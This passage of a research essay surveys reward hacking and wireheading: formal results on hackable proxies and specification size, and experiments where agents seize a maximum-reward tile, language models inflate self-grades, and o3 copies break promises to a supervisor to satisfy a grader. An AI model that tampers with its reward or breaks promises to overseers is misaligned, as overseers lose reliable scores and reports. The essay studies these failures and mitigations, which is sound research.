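Finally, as Yampolskiy warned, errors in an agent's present model can mislead it about the effects of changing itself. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines how common such errors are. It calls a model exploitable if some policy is better than another according to the model but worse in reality. It proves that every imperfect model is exploitable if the agent can choose among all policies, including random ones. The only exceptions are models that rank every policy correctly and cases in which either the model or reality makes all policies equally good.

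Most of these reversals could be too small to matter, so the paper also works out how large they can get. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the model's error, the largest gap between the probability that the model gives to any event at the next step and its real probability. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), measures how far ahead the agent plans, and it is also the highest total reward possible. Model and reality cannot both favour opposite policies by more than ε as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

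H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the horizon H is 11, and a 1% error can cause a reversal of at most 1 out of a possible 11. By the same formula, the limit at a horizon of 100 is almost 50 out of 100. An agent that plans far ahead therefore needs a much more accurate model before anyone can trust it to judge changes to itself.

### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

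These examples show that particular goals can fail, but not that all imperfect goals do. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the general question a precise form. They compare a proxy with the true reward function, which says how good each action in each state really is. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

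where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals of the two rewards. In other words, some change of policy looks like an improvement by the proxy but makes things worse in truth. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may ignore a real difference between two policies, but it may never reverse one.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room has a true value of 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because a higher proxy score never goes with a lower true value. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which has a true value of 2.

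A small change in the true values can make a proxy hackable. If cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is really worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2) above cleaning the kitchen alone (1), although their true values are 2.5 and 3.

So far, the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also choose at random, even the proxy that leaves out only the kitchen becomes hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic, half the time, has a proxy score and a true score of 0.5. One that cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen has a lower proxy score, 0.4, but a higher true score, 1.4.

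Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same score. A policy's expected reward depends linearly on how often it takes each action in each state. If different changes in these frequencies raise the proxy and the true reward fastest, some small change raises one and lowers the other. Restricting the agent to policies that score close to the best doesn't help, because they still leave room for small changes in every direction.

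If the agent instead has a finite list of policies to choose from, there is almost always an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor a perfect copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem. For example, if there are only two policies and one is truly better, a proxy that distinguishes them must either match the true ranking or reverse it. The choice of proxy can still be very narrow. In one environment with two states and two actions, there are four deterministic policies and 24 ways to rank them without ties. Reward functions can express only 12 of these rankings, and for each of those, a simpler proxy can tie only one particular pair of policies without tying all four.

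These theorems apply wherever the reward is calculated, so they cover a utility function over the true state of the world as well as a number that arrives over a wire. But a hackable proxy can still be harmless. Suppose the robot's proxy gives 1.1 for cleaning the attic and 1 for each of the other two rooms, while each room is really worth 1. The proxy is hackable because it slightly overrates the attic, yet a robot that maximises it perfectly cleans all three rooms, as it should.

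Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict. It also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true one, such as an agent that could solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, though there is no need to worry that maximising the proxy will miss these. They also write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan count fewer cases as reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does. By this standard, an imperfect proxy can be safe. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a method for correcting a proxy and proves that the best policy for the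 corrected proxy does at least as well as the reference policy. So nearly every proxy is hackable in the strict sense, but it doesn't follow that maximising every proxy ends badly.

### How much would a safe goal have to specify?

Marklund and colleagues try to give conditions under which maximising a proxy ends badly, which the strict definition leaves out. In their model, the environment determines the probability that each policy leads to each outcome. The true objective, r*, gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer fixes a proxy, r̂, before the agent learns about the environment. The agent then learns the environment completely and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy value.

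They measure the proxy's quality by its mutual information with the true objective, I(r*; r̂), which is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the designer conveys the goal in a message of fixed length, whether code, examples or people's choices between outcomes, the message must contain at least this many bits. A lower bound on the mutual information is therefore also a lower bound on how much the designer has to communicate.

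Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected result from a policy that contains no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot running an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. The primordial value, V̄, is the best expected result from an agent that knows the environment perfectly but maximises an objective unrelated to the true one. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce images that score highly. They expect V̄ to be close to zero and far below V₀.

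A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold, V†, between these baselines. The threshold must be at least V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true value when the agent maximises the unrelated objective. This definition is broader than the word "catastrophic" suggests, because with the threshold at V₀, any result worse than an untrained agent's counts as a catastrophe.

The main theorem states that an agent can avoid catastrophe only if

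I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, which is the average chance, across possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about that outcome if it tried. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits, between two biased coins whose chances of landing heads are the two probabilities in the brackets. It measures how different the coins are and grows without limit as the second probability approaches zero.

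A simplified case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose every outcome is either safe, with value 1, or unsafe, with value 0, and only one in a thousand is safe. Sort the outcomes at random into a billion groups and let the environment make just one group attainable. The agent will pick whichever outcome in that group has the highest proxy value. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so to make the agent safe half the time, the proxy has to put a safe outcome at the top of about half of all the groups. This takes an average of

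0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 4 bits

per group, or 4 billion bits in total. That is about half a gigabyte, almost all of it about outcomes that the agent can't reach.

Specifying half a gigabyte is not impossible. Marklund and colleagues get a far larger figure for their coding agent, suggesting that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes. But the D in their theorem is closer to the number of bits needed to pick out some safe outcome than to the number needed to describe a particular one. It would reach terabytes only if safe outcomes were an almost unimaginably small fraction of the total. The theorem gives the form of the requirement, but we can't calculate its size because neither that fraction nor the attainability has been measured.

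The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is an independent draw from the same distribution. Learning that one blackout is bad would then reveal nothing about a blackout that lasts a second longer. A second theorem relaxes the independence assumption by sorting outcomes into known groups. All outcomes in a group share the same value, and values are independent between groups. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the attainability of the most attainable group.

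Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because a group is no easier to attain than any one of its members if similar outcomes are equally attainable in every environment and nothing happens by chance. That conclusion seems wrong for many groups people care about. A strong chess agent can almost always win, even though it can seldom force a particular sequence of moves. If only winning mattered, the most attainable group would have a p close to 1 and the minimum would shrink to a few bits. What people want from an energy grid is much harder to put into one group, so their argument is stronger there.

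Another independence assumption is that the true values carry no information about what is attainable. But people's wishes developed in the world they live in and mostly concern things that can happen there. A designer who knows roughly which outcomes are possible can use the available bits for those, an advantage the theorem excludes.

### Why a weaker agent can do better

Under the theorem's conditions, catastrophe results from the agent's competence, because an agent that knows little about its environment can't find the outcomes that the proxy wrongly scores highly. Marklund and colleagues therefore consider an agent that maximises the proxy only a little. It starts with an equal chance of choosing each of the best uninformed policies, then multiplies each policy's chance by e^(λf), where f is the policy's expected proxy value, and rescales the chances to add up to 1.

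The number λ is the optimisation pressure. If two policies have proxy values of 1 and 0, the agent chooses each with a probability of 50% at λ = 0. At λ = 1, it chooses the first with a probability of about 73%, and at λ = 10 it almost always does.

They prove that however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero let the agent do better than V₀. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It requires only a finite number of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the uninformed policies, which looked equally good in advance, actually differ. The proof builds a proxy by adding random noise to a faint copy of the true objective. Slight pressure then moves the agent towards the better policies on average, because the noise favours none of them.

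This shows that some very weak proxies are useful, but not that any given one is. The error in a count of outages is systematic, because loosening safety thresholds always improves the count. A designer also can't learn from the theorem how much pressure is too much, or whether the gain is worth having.

Quantilisation gives a firmer guarantee if the designer has a trusted way of generating options. The agent chooses at random from the fraction f of these options that the proxy ranks highest. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, if the proxy overrates the options by at most c on average, it overrates the chosen option by at most c/f on average. With c = 0.001, the limit is 0.1 when the agent chooses from the top 1% of options and 1 when it chooses from the top 0.1%. The designer still has to know c and find a trusted source of options, and the agent has no special reason to keep choosing this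 way if it modifies itself or builds a successor.

### Objectives that judge actions

The information theorem covers only objectives that score outcomes, which Marklund and colleagues call consequentialist. A designer could score the agent's actions instead, for example by how closely they match what a person would do. But then someone has to recognise a good action, whereas a designer who scores outcomes can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

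*The Pointers Problem* finds that asking people to rank an AI's possible actions works only if they can predict what each action will do. They may lack the time or an accurate enough model of the world to do this. They may even lack the necessary concepts, as a premodern thinker would if the action involved genetic engineering.

The result of Skalse and colleagues also applies to judging actions, because their reward functions can depend on actions as well as states. A slightly wrong score for actions is still hackable. Whether it is dangerous depends on how the agent uses it. An agent that only takes the action with the highest immediate score has no reason to act now to raise its later scores. But an agent that maximises its total expected score over many steps is pursuing future approval as an outcome, so it may choose actions that make that approval easier to get, for instance by influencing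 the judge.

Marklund and colleagues leave open two other cases. Developers often stop training early and deploy a system that no longer learns, and such a system may not be maximising any fixed objective. The designer could also keep correcting the proxy while the agent acts, and so specify less in advance, but this brings back the problems of ambiguous evidence and agents that resist correction.

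### Is proxy capture a kind of wireheading?

Majha and colleagues treat wireheading and misspecification as separate failures. In wireheading, as they define it, the agent corrupts its own structure to get the maximum reward without achieving the designer's goal. Misspecification is a flaw in the reward function, which the agent exploits without changing its own structure. They conjecture that an agent's goals can conflict with its designer's in only these two ways.

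They also propose testing for wireheading by asking whether the agent would behave differently without access to its internal parts. In one of their examples, an agent in a boat-racing game circles the same spot to collect points and never finishes the race. It would do the same without that access, so it isn't wireheading. The cleaning robot that edits its memory is wireheading, because it would otherwise have to go back to cleaning.

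Skalse and colleagues instead treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They point out that a reward function could penalise every kind of tampering if the state of the world includes the effects of tampering. On this view, a function that doesn't is just another bad specification. This is right about the mathematical function, but an agent that maximises the output of a physical device has a reason to tamper with the device even if the function the device evaluates is perfect.

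A participant in the 2011 forum discussion also conflated the two failures. He argued that the more obvious danger for utility maximisers was "fake utility", and asked how anyone could tell a system to maximise temperature and not "some kind of proxy or perception of temperature". To see the difference, suppose a designer wants an agent to keep a living room warm. If the agent's utility is the thermometer's reading, it can raise the reading by holding a match to the thermometer. If its utility is the real temperature, and the designer forgot to set an upper limit, it will leave the thermometer alone and keep heating the room until the furniture catches fire.

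The match is wireheading, because the agent takes over the process that produces its score, and also proxy capture, because the reading rises while the room stays cold. The fire is only proxy capture. The grid agent in Marklund and colleagues' example does both. It loosens the safety thresholds, which really reduces outages, and alters the simulator that tests its code, which takes over part of the scoring.

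Both failures can fall under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people use it as a target. Demski and Garrabrant suggest two ways to classify wireheading under this law. It could be an extreme case, in which the highest-scoring options lie far outside the range where the measure worked. Or it could be a causal case, in which the agent raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect what the designer wanted, like carrying an umbrella to make it rain.

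The remedies differ, though. Making utility depend on the air temperature instead of the thermometer reading removes the reason to use the match but does not prevent the fire. That requires a better description of what the designer wants, or an agent that optimises less hard.

The two failures also tend to affect the world differently. An agent that can easily set its score to the maximum, and has no reason to keep it there, may do nothing further, so its designer loses little beyond the use of the machine. An agent that pursues a flawed goal about the world has to keep changing the world to raise its score. This difference disappears if the wireheading agent plans far ahead, because it then has a reason to guard its score against anyone who might interfere, as Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser guards its code.

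## What have experiments with built agents shown?

Nobody can run AIXI, but researchers have built small agents and trained language models that can change their own scores, and many of these systems do. Finding out why is harder, because a system can tamper with its reward without having reward as its goal.

### A tile that sets the reward to its maximum

For *AIXIjs*, Aslanides programmed an approximation of AIXI that runs in a web browser and searches a small maze for a tile that dispenses reward. The agent considers a limited set of possible environments instead of all computable ones, and it plans six steps ahead by sampling possible futures.

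In one demonstration, a tile alters the agent's sensors so that every later percept carries a reward of about 10^16, the largest whole number that the programming language handles reliably. The agent first looks for the ordinary dispenser, but once the sensor-altering tile is within six steps, it abandons the search and goes straight to that tile. After that, every action earns the same maximum reward, so the agent has no reason to do anything useful.

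Aslanides writes that for a reinforcement learner whose goal is to maximise reward, wireheading is "almost by definition" the most rational thing to do. Rational here means choosing the plan with the highest expected reward, and nothing else in the maze gives nearly as much reward as the tile. The outcome therefore follows from the agent's goal and the maze's layout, and can be predicted without running the program. Like Everitt and Hutter's toy test of value learning, the demonstration mainly confirms that the code implements the equations correctly.

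The experiment shows that tampering doesn't require unlimited computing power or much foresight. But the agent headed for the tile before it had stood there, so its model must already have included the tile's effect. A real agent would have to discover that effect.

### Language models that grade their own work

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news stories in one sentence. An external measure scored the answers from 0 to 1. Over 500 rounds, the REINFORCE training algorithm made outputs more likely if their reward was above the recent average and less likely if it was below.

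The experiment had three conditions. In the control condition, the reward was the external score. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was its reward. The last two conditions used the same grading prompt, so any difference between them comes from the model's control over its reward, not from the act of grading.

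When Llama's grades for its own summaries determined its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the external score was only about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting also measured grade inflation, the average grade minus the average external score. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it was not. Control over the reward therefore added about 0.37 to existing overconfidence of about 0.55. For film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward and around zero or below when it was not.

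Africa and Ting also prove that tampering is the best policy for a reward maximiser in this situation, as Ring and Orseau had argued for the delusion box. If tampering always gives a reward of 1 and honest work gives at most 0.2, such an agent forgoes at least 0.8 with each honest step. In a forum post of the same title, they therefore call wireheading "the correct solution" to the problem they gave the models.

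The proof applies to an agent whose goal is reward, but the experiment does not show that the models had this goal. In the selfgrade condition, a high grade always brought a high reward, so REINFORCE would have made high grades more common even in a model with no concept of reward. Once a model always gave itself top marks, the quality of its answers no longer affected its reward, so nothing was training it to do the task.

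Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat tampering and honest work as two sources of reward that they can add together. But a correct answer adds nothing to a grade that is already at the maximum, so Mistral may have kept getting answers right only because training did not remove that ability. Both models are small, and one of the researchers says in the forum discussion that they are interested in trying a reasoning model with more than 100 billion parameters.

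### Agents that could tamper and earned less

Sometimes an agent would earn more by doing the task as well as tampering. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A quick solution earned a reward of almost 1. The agents also earned reward for relieving three artificial "needs", including a need to see new things. Each need starts at 0.5, and the agent's overall drive, D, is the sum of their squares, which is 0.75 at the start. The extra reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls:

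r_t = D_t − D_(t+1)

Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the total is D_0 − D_T. The drive can't be negative, so this total never exceeds 0.75.

Some agents had an extra action that reset all their needs to zero. They could earn at most 0.75 without solving the maze, however often they used this action. A typical shortest solution took 17 steps and earned a further 0.98. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each maze and found a solution worth more than 0.75 in every one. The best plans in this check used the reset once or twice and still reached the goal.

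The trained agents did much worse. They learned to solve the maze in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second maze, the figures were 20 of 20 and 0 of 20. The agents with the reset action kept behaving almost at random, so they missed most of the available reward as well as the goal. In the first maze, a penalty of 0.1 for each reset was enough to make them succeed in every run.

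*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar failure with rewards that an automatic search had designed. Agents solved the task in 20 of 20 runs when they had no reset action and in 4 of 20 when they had one. Near the end of training, the agents with the reset action used it on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing at random among the seven available actions.

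An ideal reward maximiser would have tampered briefly in Metoyer's mazes and then solved them. The trained agents were failing to learn, which is a different problem from the one in the theory. An agent that fails its task when it can alter its reward is therefore not necessarily pursuing reward. (Metoyer's agents saw only part of the maze, so the best plan available to them may have earned less than the best plan for an agent that saw all of it.)

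### Trained by reward or aiming at reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that training an agent with reward does not generally give it reward as a goal. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin was probably processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens its tendency to put rubbish away. If the robot later learns that a button delivers the reward, it has no automatic reason to press the button. It may have a reason not to, because pressing it could train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing up rubbish. The realistic agent that refuses to rewrite its goal reasons the same way.

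Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. AIXI is designed to be a reward optimiser, but a trained network is not necessarily one. Turner compares training with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but did not make that their overriding goal.

Turner's argument covers REINFORCE and PPO, the algorithm Metoyer used, but those experiments do not refute it. Turner accepts that an agent that happens to press the button early in training may learn to press it more, and advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the effects of pressing it. Africa and Ting's models could set their own reward from the first round, so training could have reinforced this behaviour without making reward the models' goal.

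The argument is weaker for language models trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. If such a model reasons about how to satisfy its grader and then receives a high reward, training may reinforce that kind of reasoning. Turner says his essay does not analyse how starting from a pretrained language model changes the outcome.

A test called Tomato Watering shows how hard it can be to infer a motive from a score. The agent has to water tomatoes, but one tile makes every tomato look watered, much as a delusion box would. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave a text version to four language models without training them on it. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the observed reward but only 3.41 on the hidden score, which counts tomatoes that are really watered. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both.

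GPT-5-mini's gap is consistent with the model using the false view to gain reward. But the prompts did not explain the goal or the reward, so the model could also have reached the tile by accident or mistaken what it saw there for success. It also did not exploit the tile fully, since its observed reward was far below the possible maximum of about 55. Qwen3-235B-Instruct may have preferred real watering, but it may equally have failed to find the shortcut. It got only about a third of the possible hidden score.

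Rare tampering is just as ambiguous. In a 2024 study, the AI company Anthropic tested whether language models that had learned simpler ways of gaming their tasks would go on to alter their own reward. Some did so without being trained to, at a rate below 1%, and further training against gaming did not eliminate the tampering. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the preparatory training was artificial and that it is uncertain whether models would tamper in more natural conditions. The low rate also doesn't show that the models had a goal other than reward, since they might have overlooked the opportunity or avoided it because they expected someone to notice.

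One way to investigate a model's motive is to change what it believes its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents that said the grader rewarded completing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete its task by breaking the promise.

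| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise if the grader wanted completion | Broke the promise if the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late copies followed the grader's supposed wishes much more closely. In harmless matters of coding style, later copies also increasingly favoured the grader's preference over those of users and the company's leadership. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but it failed on three of four tests for the model trained to please users.

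These results are evidence against assuming that training by reward leaves a model indifferent to reward. But they come from a single training run, and the method does not distinguish a model that pursues approval as an end from one that pursues it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The models also could not take over the grader in this test. The promise test does not show that the models are reward optimisers by Turner's definition, because the grader's supposed reward for breaking the promise came from completing the task. A test of that definition would have to offer reward for leaving the task undone.

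### Changing the goal while keeping ability fixed

Africa and Ting varied whether the model's grade counted, and Metoyer varied whether the agent could reset its needs, so both experiments changed the opportunity to tamper. Finding out whether tampering comes from intelligence or from the goal requires comparing equally capable agents that have the same opportunity but different goals.

Some experiments come closer to answering the question by changing how an agent learns. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) compared standard learning algorithms with a version that asks for feedback on an action chosen separately from the one the agent takes. The standard algorithms give the agent an incentive to tamper with a user's feedback. In a simulated 3D environment, the modified agent performed well without tampering. The theoretical guarantee assumes that tampering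 shifts the feedback by the same amount whichever action the agent asks about.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, kept more of the agent the same by comparing an ordinary learner with a modified one that had the same starting weights, stored experience and settings. When the modified agent receives an unexpected reward, it simulates further training with and without that experience, then scores the two resulting policies by its current values. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In effect, it judges changes to itself as the realistic agent does.

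In one task, the true reward per step is 1 for diamonds and -1 for rocks, but a switch changes the observed reward for rocks to 10. The ordinary learner pursued the false reward, while the modified one continued to favour diamonds. Across seven environments, including Tomato Watering, the modified agents achieved true rewards comparable to those of agents trained on the true reward.

This supports the theoretical claim that an agent's response to a chance to tamper depends on which values it uses to judge the result. But the comparison does not hold ability completely fixed, because the modified agents did extra computation and usually had access to the environment's true dynamics when they simulated the two policies. In Tomato Watering, Opryshko and colleagues supplied a model free of the delusion. The agents also needed initial experience without successful tampering to learn the values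 they later protected.

A cleaner experiment would use two agents with the same world model, planner and experience. One would score plans by the reward it expected to receive, and the other by the state of the world it expected to bring about. The experimenter would check that both predicted the effects of tampering correctly and did equally well when tampering was impossible. The experimenter would then make tampering possible and repeat the test with better planners. If ability alone leads to tampering, the second agent should also begin to tamper as its planning improves.

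The software in *AIXIjs* could run a similar experiment, because one line of code defines each agent's utility function and the agents can share the same planner. The thesis describes the tampering demonstration only for the reward maximiser. It also shows why an experimenter should measure ability instead of assuming it, because in an ordinary maze two knowledge seekers with the same settings earned more reward than the agent designed to maximise it. The knowledge seekers were drawn to the reward dispenser because it was the only source of randomness, but Aslanides could not explain why the reward maximiser did worse.

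The experiment is harder with language models because no single line of code contains the goal, and training that changes the goal may also change the model's abilities. Researchers could train two copies towards different goals, match their performance on tasks that offer no chance to tamper, and use a method like Højmark's to check whether their goals really differ. Giving both copies control of their scores would test the effect of the goal only after these steps.
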